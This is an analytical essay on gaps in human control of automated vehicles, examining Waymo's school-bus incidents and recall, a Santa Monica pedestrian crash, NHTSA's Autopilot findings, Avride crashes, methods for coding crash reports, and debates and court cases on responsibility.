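By January, Waymo had already recalled its software over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. NHTSA had begun investigating on 17 October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo explained the defect in a December filing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, NHTSA, 2025). Its cars had rules against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other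 road users' behaviour. As a result, the system could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road.

This is also a tracking failure, but designers caused it. The vehicles prioritised keeping out of a bus's way, which is usually sensible, over the more important need to stay still in case children were crossing. The first known event occurred on 22 September, and engineers identified the behaviour in October. Waymo installed its fix between 5 and 17 November, then recalled 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

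Waymo cars continued to pass school buses improperly after the software update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026, at least four of them after the update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March. The defect described in the recall filing differs from what happened on 12 January, when the car moved off after a remote agent's reply. A change to how the software responds to school buses cannot, by itself, prevent remote staff from giving wrong answers.

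On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved considerably and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it. NHTSA had not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB had not yet issued a final report on 12 January.

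The most revealing evidence for tracing concerns Waymo's managers. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked the company to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient. Its managers might reasonably have believed this at the time, but by mid-January they knew that violations had continued, and they could still have suspended service at those hours. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use for suspending service in such a case, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety operators in the cars.

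Waymo's recall shows that it accepted some responsibility, and its filing shows that its engineers understood at least one cause. This evidence supports partial tracing, but the public record does not establish whether any one manager had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A reviewer would also want to know whether the agent in Michigan understood that the car would act on a single word.

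Waymo argued that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. To test that claim, a reviewer would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Even if the cars proved safer, that would not explain why they kept passing stopped buses after the company thought it had solved the problem.

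#### Why incidents without a crash matter

In another Austin incident, a Waymo car stopped briefly for a bus and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street. The outcome depended partly on where the student was at that moment, so the lack of a collision does not rule out a control gap.

Repeated incidents can also be better evidence about tracking than a single crash, because two dozen encounters with buses cover a wider range of situations than one. If many of them involve the same behaviour, bad luck is a poor explanation.

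Companies do not have to report traffic violations that happen without a crash, so these are missing from federal crash notices. Cameras on a school bus in Austin recorded vehicles passing its stop arms, which gave investigators a record that did not come from Waymo. A reviewer of driverless cars should therefore look for citations, complaints from cities and footage from other vehicles, as well as crash reports.

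Waymo countered in its recall filing that its cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This second layer of protection is useful, but it works only if the car detects a child soon enough to stop. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car in California could not stop in time.

### Santa Monica: control before the child appeared

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to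 the kerb with minor injuries.

Nobody could have helped the car remotely in time. It is harder to tell whether any driver or driving system could have avoided the child. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said she "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. The company also claims, based on its own model of an attentive human driver, that such a driver would have hit her at a higher speed.

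That claim may be right, but a model that begins when the child appears can only compare reactions. It can't show whether a careful driver would have been going slower. Suppose, for illustration, that the girl came into view five metres ahead. A car travelling at 17 mph that began braking at 7 m/s² after 0.2 seconds would hit her at about 7 mph. A human driver who took 0.8 seconds to react would hit her at the full 17 mph. At 10 mph, the automated car would stop with more than 2.5 metres to spare, and the human driver would stop at about the point where she was crossing.

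The speed on approach therefore matters more than how quickly the car braked. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the impact. A car going 17 mph covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. A reviewer needs the speed record for the seconds before the impact to establish whether the car was already above 15 mph inside the slower zone.

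Obeying the speed limit might not have been enough. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a federal investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution in those conditions. NHTSA says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. In both accounts, vehicles hid part of the road while children were arriving.

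The tracking test should therefore focus on whether the car responded to signs that a hidden child might appear. Waymo's records could help show this. If its cars regularly slowed on this street at drop-off time but not on a Sunday morning, that would be evidence of tracking. If they drove at the same speed both times, the software probably ignored a reason that most people would consider important. The public evidence does not yet settle whether the car met the tracking test. It does not settle tracing either, because it does not identify who set the car's speed near schools or what they knew about the danger.

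On the available facts, perhaps no controller could have prevented the crash in the last moments. There would still be a control gap if the software could not recognise the danger of a crowded school street and Waymo had given nobody a way to compensate, for example by setting a lower speed or avoiding the street at drop-off time. For now, the appropriate entry is "unknown".

Waymo's response after the impact was better than Cruise's in San Francisco. The Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote agent in Novi called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. This order gave the agent a chance to assess the situation before the car moved again. In San Francisco, a bystander raised the alarm, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had contacted the emergency services. NHTSA is still examining Waymo's response.

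## Looking for control gaps across many reports

A single well-documented crash can show how a control gap arose. To learn whether the gap recurs, a reviewer has to apply the same questions to many reports, most of them much less detailed than an NTSB investigation, and record the answers so that someone else can check them.

### Turning the definition into codes

A code is a question with a fixed list of answers. Coders tend to go by impression when they have to decide outright whether a report shows a control gap. It works better to split the definition of a control gap into parts, write a code for each part, and derive the verdict from the answers.

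| Code | Question for the coder | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| System limit | Did the situation exceed what the driving system could handle? | Yes, no, unknown |
| Role | Who was supposed to step in? | Driver, safety operator, remote staff, nobody, unknown |
| Time | Could an attentive person in that role have prevented the crash? | Yes, no, borderline, unknown |
| Response | What did the person do about the hazard? | Nothing, acted late, acted in time, unknown |
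| Predictable lapse | Is there evidence that many people in that role would have stopped paying attention? | Yes, no, unknown |

The verdict is a gap in time if the system could not handle the situation and an attentive person had no time to act. It is a gap in attention if an attentive person had time, but the actual person did nothing or acted late, and such lapses were predictable from the evidence, as in the Tempe crash. It is "unknown" if a missing answer could change the verdict, as it would be for the Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. Driverless crashes in which nobody had the job of stepping in need separate codes for managers and designers.

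Two people should code the same reports independently, after practising on a few that will not count. It helps to hide the company's name and the injuries, because both can influence a coder's judgment. The coders then measure their agreement before they discuss any differences. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

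Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Both find a gap in 4, each finds a gap in 5 that the other doesn't, and neither finds one in the other 86. They agree on 90% of the reports, but on only 4 of the 14 that either coder flagged. Because each coder finds gaps in only 9 reports, chance alone would produce about 84% agreement, and kappa is only 0.39.

Coders need the option to answer "unknown", and the reviewer should publish how often they used it. If 20 of 100 reports show a gap, 50 do not and 30 are unknown, the true share of reports with a gap is between 20% and 50%. Dropping the unknown cases would give 29%, which looks more precise than the evidence allows.

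### Early reviews of Californian reports

In one of the first reviews, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) studied all 26 crashes that companies had reported between September 2014 and March 2017. The car was driving itself in 16 crashes, a person was driving in four, and the test driver had taken over before the impact in the other six. The system never disengaged itself, and it reacted to the coming collision in only three crashes. In those three, it tried to brake, but the driver took control and tried something else.

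Favarò and colleagues offered two explanations for the lack of system-initiated disengagements: cautious drivers may have acted first, or the system may not have detected the danger. A control-gap review needs to distinguish between them, because the first means supervision was working and the second is a silent failure. To do so, the reviewer would need to know how much time the driver had.

Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes, about double the share for conventional cars. Favarò and colleagues took this as a sign that the technology was effectively preventing other types of crash. They may be partly right, but the state required a test driver in every car, and the reports don't include collisions that those drivers prevented.

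By June 2019 there were 167 crash reports. Alambeigi and colleagues removed the crashes of cars under manual control, which left 114, and identified 18 that happened during a transfer of control. They settled each classification by discussion and did not publish a measure of agreement. They then used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how strongly each narrative is associated with each group.

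One of the five topics Alambeigi and colleagues identified centred on the words "manual", "control" and "took". Nearly all of the 18 transfer crashes belonged to it, but only half of the crashes in the topic involved a manual disengagement. That may explain why they wrote that crashes associated with transitions made up nearly 30% of the database, when 18 of 114 is 16%. A topic is a pattern of words, so a reviewer cannot use its size as a count of events.

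The researchers' choices also affect what the method can find. Measures of fit pointed to two, five, ten or 13 topics, and the researchers chose five. They also deleted words that appeared in most narratives, including "driver", "autonomous" and "mode". Deleting them was sensible for separating types of crash, but those words could help a reviewer looking for problems of human control.

In the crash narratives, most crashes involving a transfer of control followed the driver's own decision to take over, whereas most experiments had tested how drivers respond to an alert. The drivers were all test drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they may not represent ordinary owners.

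### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, numbered EA22-002, examined directly what drivers could have done. It ran from June 2022 to April 2024. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), analysts reviewed 956 crashes and set 489 aside. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- **Frontal collisions (211).** The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path.
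- **Loss of grip (145).** The car left the road in slippery conditions, outside Tesla's recommendations for using the system.
- **Accidental override (111).** The driver's movement of the wheel switched off the automated steering, apparently without the driver realising, while the cruise control stayed on.

After an accidental override, a log would record the driver as steering, but the driver might believe the car was. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analysed 55 of these crashes in detail. In 43 of them, the crash happened less than five seconds after the override.

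The 489 crashes that NHTSA set aside included 131 with too little data and 165 in which another vehicle was at fault. A reviewer looking for control gaps should keep the 165, although excluding them made sense in a search for defects. In the 2016 Florida crash, for example, the lorry driver failed to give way, but the Tesla still could not handle the situation.

For 109 frontal collisions, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column of the table, which does not come from NHTSA, applies the reaction times of 1.8 to 2.8 seconds for supervising drivers and assumes braking at 7 m/s². At 65 mph, such a driver would need to see a stationary obstacle when it is still 3.9 to 4.9 seconds away to stop in time.

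| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Could an attentive supervising driver have stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | Yes |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | Yes, at most speeds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | Depends on speed and reaction time |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Almost certainly not |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54% of those measured. NHTSA's detailed analysis included another 34 frontal collisions with insufficient data. With those included, the share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. NHTSA said an attentive driver would have had time to "avoid or mitigate" all the frontal collisions. That wording covers even the cases with the least warning, because late braking can still reduce the force of an impact.

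In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. Together with the visibility times, this suggests that inattention was a more common problem than lack of time.

The drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's engagement checks. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* described an earlier stage of the inquiry, which covered crashes at emergency scenes. In 11 of these crashes, the drivers took no evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although the data indicated that their hands were on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute, and four never gave one. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to really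 take over.

NHTSA concluded that weak checks on drivers, combined with a system that did much of the driving, had produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. NHTSA said this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. A control gap is different because it concerns the capacity of the person who has to step in. But a driver who expects the car to stop for a fire engine is less likely to watch for one, so mistaken expectations can produce a gap in attention.

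The evidence about what the drivers expected is indirect, and weaker than the evidence about how they behaved. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver persisted, while other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also argued that the name "Autopilot" encourages people to trust the system too much. These are good reasons to expect overconfidence, but neither closing document cites interviews with the drivers who crashed.

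Tesla recalled the system in December 2023. NHTSA's analysis therefore describes earlier versions of its checks on drivers.

### Avride: an operator in every car

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a company whose automated cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which involved an alleged minor injury. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles, did not slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The automated system was driving in all 16 crashes, with an operator in the driver's seat.

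*Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) found that only one of 16 crashes had any mention of the operator trying to intervene. The other 15 operators may also have tried to intervene, so the response code for those crashes is "unknown" until someone has checked the videos.

Avride gave its own explanation in August, when it recalled earlier versions of its software on 223 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), states that sudden sideways manoeuvres could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". If so, the control gap in these crashes was a lack of time, and a more attentive operator might have made no difference. The admission is unusually direct, but it also lets Avride avoid questions about how well it trained and supervised its operators.

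The explanation applies to sideways manoeuvres, so it does not cover every crash. Jones reported that one car hit a Dumpster, and an alert operator may have had plenty of time to see a stationary object. A reviewer needs to judge separately whether the operator in that crash had time to react. Giving all 16 crashes the same verdict would probably be wrong for some of them.

Even a narrative that mentions the operator may not show whether there was a control gap. In a July 2026 notice, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Avride wrote that the safety driver "attempted to avoid the conflict but was unable to". This establishes that the driver tried, but not how much time the driver had.

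The Avride files also show why reviewers must count crashes instead of filings. NHTSA listed 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the same report, which leaves 16. Avride's own filing refers to 21 incidents.

### Why crash reports hide successful supervision

Suppose a driving system meets 1,000 situations it cannot handle, and its supervisors prevent a crash in 990 of them. The other ten end in crashes, so a reviewer who sees only the crash reports will find that supervisors failed 100% of the time, when the true rate is 1%.

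The next table compares four invented fleets that have each driven a million miles.

| Fleet | Situations the system could not handle | Share rescued by supervisors | Crashes | Share rescued in the crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0% |
| B | 20 | 50% | 10 | 0% |
| C | 200 | 99% | 2 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |

Fleets A and B have the same crash rate, but A has a poor driving system with effective supervisors, while B has a much better system whose supervisors fail half the time. C and D have equally low crash rates, but in D nobody manages to intervene. This may be a complete control gap that rarely matters because the system rarely needs help. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show whether a fleet has a control gap.

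An average can also hide a gap. If fleet A's ten crashes all began with a swerve that nobody could have corrected in time, the fleet has a control gap for swerves, even though supervisors handled the other 990 situations. Crash reports are useful for finding such a group of situations, but they cannot show what share of all failures it represents.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area, almost all of it with a trained operator in the car. Each time the operator took over, Waymo simulated what its software would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 actual contacts, and the simulations produced 29 more that the operators had apparently prevented.

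| Type of contact | Happened | Prevented, according to simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on or sideswipe, opposite directions | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Struck by a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 |

Rear-end contacts make up 78% of the contacts that happened, but only 34% when prevented contacts are included. A reviewer with only the crash reports might conclude that the system handled junctions almost perfectly. Favarò and colleagues drew this inference from the Californian crashes.

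The simulated contacts are less certain than the actual ones because Waymo's own models predicted how other road users would have reacted, and they allowed only one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that future models could give different results. The data also come from highly trained operators using 2019 software, so the number of rescues is weak evidence about private owners or current cars.

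### Near misses, disengagements and exposure

A reviewer needs records of supervisors' successes to calculate how often they succeed. Near-miss records are the most useful because they can show when the hazard appeared, when the person acted and how much time was left. Avride identified its problem with sideways manoeuvres after reviewing its crashes together with near-miss and disengagement records. Federal rules do not require companies to report near misses, so outside reviewers seldom have these records.

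Disengagement records are easier to find, since California has required testing companies to file them every year. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) converts the records from 2014 to 2019 into a consistent format. But a disengagement does not necessarily prevent a crash. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of disengagements would not have led to any contact. A company with many disengagements may have a weak system, cautious operators or a broad definition of disengagement.

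Companies have also filed these records unevenly. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, noted that Tesla claimed no disengagements in the first reporting period. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times, which averaged 0.83 seconds. Other companies gave upper limits such as "less than one second". Reaction times grew longer as the cars covered more miles, which could mean that test drivers had come to trust the system. Crash reports could not show this trend because they leave out ordinary take-overs.

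Exposure data measure the opportunity for something to go wrong, such as miles driven, hours of supervision or stopped school buses encountered. A reviewer with data on hours of supervision could test whether rescues become less reliable late in a shift. Exposure by type of road would show whether crashes cluster at junctions because the system is weak there or because the cars spend most of their time there.

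Even crash rates can be hard to establish. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to US police. The agency therefore did not base its Autopilot finding on a simple comparison of crash rates. It also considered how long hazards had been visible and what drivers had done.

Even a reliable crash rate does not measure human control. Jang cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. That is substantial evidence about safety, but it is compatible with the events in Austin, where Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

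### Coding the federal notices

NHTSA analysts have coded 1,493 crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) reports that the share of crashes with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in 2025 among cars and other light vehicles. A drop in crashes with a safety driver on board might therefore mean only that fewer cars had one.

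The analysts recorded whether a safety driver had intentionally disengaged the system before the crash. The driver had done so in 24 sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, and the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in eight of them. With no safety driver, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in only eight of 242 such sideswipes. Taking over may have made some crashes worse, or drivers may have taken over mainly when their car was already about to hit something. The codes do not include how much time the driver had, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

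Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to code the narratives in the notices, and compared the mix of crash types with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Of 2,450 incidents, 828 fell within the years that the national sample covered, and up to 576 of those were driverless. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human crashes. The range for single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times.

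These figures show each crash type's share of the total, not the risk of crashing. If driverless cars had twice as many crashes of every type, the shares would stay the same. The coding scheme also had no field for what a safety operator or remote agent did, so the study cannot show control gaps directly.

It does provide useful evidence about automated coding. Jang checked the model's answers against boxes that the companies had filled in on the same forms but that the model had not seen. Where a comparison was possible, the model was right 93% of the time about whether the system was engaged at impact, and 74% of the time about the type of crash. Overall accuracy can hide poor results on rare categories, just as 90% agreement did for the two coders. The model was 87% accurate at identifying which vehicle struck the other, yet it missed most of the crashes in which the automated vehicle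 struck the other vehicle.

Jang also edited 50 narratives to test whether the model changed its judgment of whether people would report a crash to the police when it should. Adding an injury or another relevant fact almost always had the right effect. But edits that should have made no difference changed the answer about 18% of the time, and renaming the company changed it 14% of the time. The renaming result is a good reason to hide company names from models as well as from human coders.

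A language model cannot recover details that the company left out of its narrative. At least 20 of the 112 narratives about crashes with a deployed airbag did not mention the airbag. Jang instructed the model to answer "unknown" when a narrative did not include the requested information, and a control-gap review needs the same rule.

The model is more useful for searching. It could extract the exact words about a warning, a take-over or an attempt to brake from thousands of notices, and two people could then judge whether there was enough time to act. These reviewers should also read a random sample of the notices in which the model found nothing, because they would otherwise not see any interventions it missed.

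## Assigning responsibility and checking the repair

A control gap does not by itself show who is to blame for a crash. Suppose two carmakers sell Level 2 features that brake too late for stationary lorries, and ordinary drivers of either car cannot react in time. The first company tested its feature with 200 drivers and saw no sign of the problem before the first crash. The second had records of near misses and did nothing about them. The gap is the same in both cars, but only the second company's managers ignored a danger they knew about.

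A driver may also be at fault for being unable to intervene, like the drunk driver in the discussion of tracing. A reviewer therefore has to ask what each person knew and what they could have changed before the crash. Compensation and repair are separate from fault. A company may owe money for a harm it could not have foreseen, and a road authority that did nothing wrong may be best able to prevent the next crash.

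### Responsibility gaps and their critics

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict. If it then harms someone, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

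This does not fit the best-documented crashes very well, because the software did roughly what its makers could have expected. Uber's engineers had written the rule that delayed braking by one second in Tempe, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a lorry crossing the road, as one did in Florida.

In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci gave a broader account, arguing that gaps in responsibility can arise because a system is opaque or complex, even if it does not learn. They distinguished four gaps, which Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) summarise in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*. The examples in the table are invented.

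| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can legitimately blame | Two suppliers' software interacts in a way that neither could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | An engineer cannot explain why the car ignored a lorry |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens of a public agency's decision | Residents cannot find out why the state allowed tests on their street |
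| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their obligations, and able and motivated to meet them | A manager does not think that checking supervisors' recordings is his job |

A crash can involve one of these gaps without the others. Uber had no manager whose only job was to assess risk, which suggests a gap in active responsibility. But there was no obvious culpability gap, because investigators could identify both the operator's conduct and the company's decisions. Active responsibility is the kind most closely related to the tracing test, since both depend on what people understood and accepted before the crash.

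Some philosophers deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. In a 2016 article on military robots, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that the crucial moral question is whether a machine distributes risk fairly, and that public authorities have a duty to regulate its design. Engineers build machines to a tolerance, meaning an acceptable rate of failure. A reviewer applying this approach to a car would ask who set the tolerance, whether the manufacturer met it and whether the user stayed within the intended conditions. If all of them did their part, a death may be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented flood.

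Daniel Tigard argues more generally in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible process with several parts, such as asking for reasons, demanding changes and imposing penalties. When blame is not appropriate, the other responses remain available.

The critics are right that somebody can usually answer for the harm a car causes, because a company chose to sell the car and an authority allowed it on the road. But someone can answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. In the example of the two suppliers, the manufacturer could explain the fault, compensate the victim and correct the software, and the victim still could not fairly blame anyone. A company that can answer for a harm may also fail to do so, as Cruise did when it gave regulators incomplete reports.

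Calvert, Johnsen and George also mention the possibility, which they attribute to the philosopher John Danaher, that human responsibility may not always be necessary. They reply that this is not how the world currently works, especially in traffic. A reviewer can leave that debate open and still examine the people who set the acceptable risk, designed the person's task and approved the car before concluding that nobody is responsible.

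### Blame for the nearest person

Blame can also fall wrongly on a human operator who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

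In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested whether the public assigns blame in this way. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each one of five short scenarios. In every scenario, a partially automated car had driven successfully for a long time before it met a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver, "Robyn", to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

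The scenarios differed only in what Robyn had been doing: watching the road, choosing a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated her awareness of the situation and her ability to take control on 100-point scales. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were. The researchers excluded 12 people who failed attention checks.

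Participants recognised that distraction made it harder to intervene. Under the researchers' model, average awareness ratings were about 81 for the attentive driver and 34 for the distracted ones, and participants who thought the driver, Robyn, was less aware also thought she was less able to take control. But rating her as less able had no significant effect on how responsible they held her.

Distracted drivers received about 15 points more blame than the attentive driver, but the margin of error was wide and the true difference could be close to zero. (The 15 points is the published coefficient, 10.2, multiplied by 1.5 to account for how the researchers coded the groups.) The car received about 65 points less blame than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Neither the car nor the manufacturer received significantly more blame when the driver was less able to intervene.

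Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they think responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. That principle is too simple for some of their scenarios. Robyn chose to read the news, which made her less able to react, just as the drunk driver chose to drink. She did not choose to let her mind wander, so it is more troubling that participants blamed her about as much for daydreaming as for using the car's screen.

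The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants rated "responsibility" in general, so someone who gave Robyn 90 may have meant that the law required her to watch the road, not that she was a bad person. The published summary describes the long daydream as lasting "a few seconds", the same as the short one, which may have hidden some of the effect of duration. The scenarios also did not mention that people struggle to monitor automation, and many participants may not have known this, since 137 had never driven a partially automated car and 64 did so rarely.

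The written explanations suggest that learning about human limits could change how much responsibility people assign to a driver. Most participants argued that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention or reaction speed assigned her less responsibility. But they may already have been more sympathetic to drivers, so a better test would give some participants the research on vigilance and compare their ratings with those of participants who had not seen it.

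### What the courts decided in Arizona and Florida

In the Tempe case, only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case partly fits Elish's description. The operator had no say in Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and delay the braking, but she alone received a criminal sentence. She was still partly at fault, because she was streaming a television programme and an attentive operator would have had time to respond. Her plea establishes that she committed an offence, but not how much of the responsibility was hers, since a criminal court cannot assign a share to a company that is not on trial.

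A civil jury in Florida could divide the fault for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensatory damages at $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in total losses. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish bad conduct and do not depend on the percentage of fault.

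Nothing in these accounts suggests that a driver watching the road would have lacked time to stop. Tesla also argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The argument for Tesla's share of the blame has to rest on how the company designed and presented Autopilot. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reported the plaintiffs' argument that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash.

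The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave badly even when the driver is mainly at fault, so the percentages of fault cannot determine whether Tesla deserved punishment.

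Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplied only Tesla's share of those damages, the punitive award would be limited to about $128 million.

The objection with the widest consequences comes from a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce, which argues that product liability law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). If the court agreed, a company might escape liability for leaving out a safeguard that would have closed a control gap, as long as its competitors left it out too.

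*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the collision. Until the court rules, the 33% is one jury's judgment of one crash, and a reviewer should not use it as a standard share for manufacturers.

### Assigning duties before a crash

Legislators can decide who must answer for a car's driving before anyone is hurt, whereas courts divide responsibility afterwards. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone having to watch it and be ready to intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

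| Party | Main duty under the Act |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | Ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally |
| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could take control | Be fit to drive and take over when the car issues a "transition demand" |
| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | Oversee the journey and respond to problems |

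While the self-driving feature is on, a user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but still has other duties, such as insuring it. A transition demand must give the user enough time to take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. If the user ignores the demand, the immunity ends when that time runs out. Insurers compensate injured people first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

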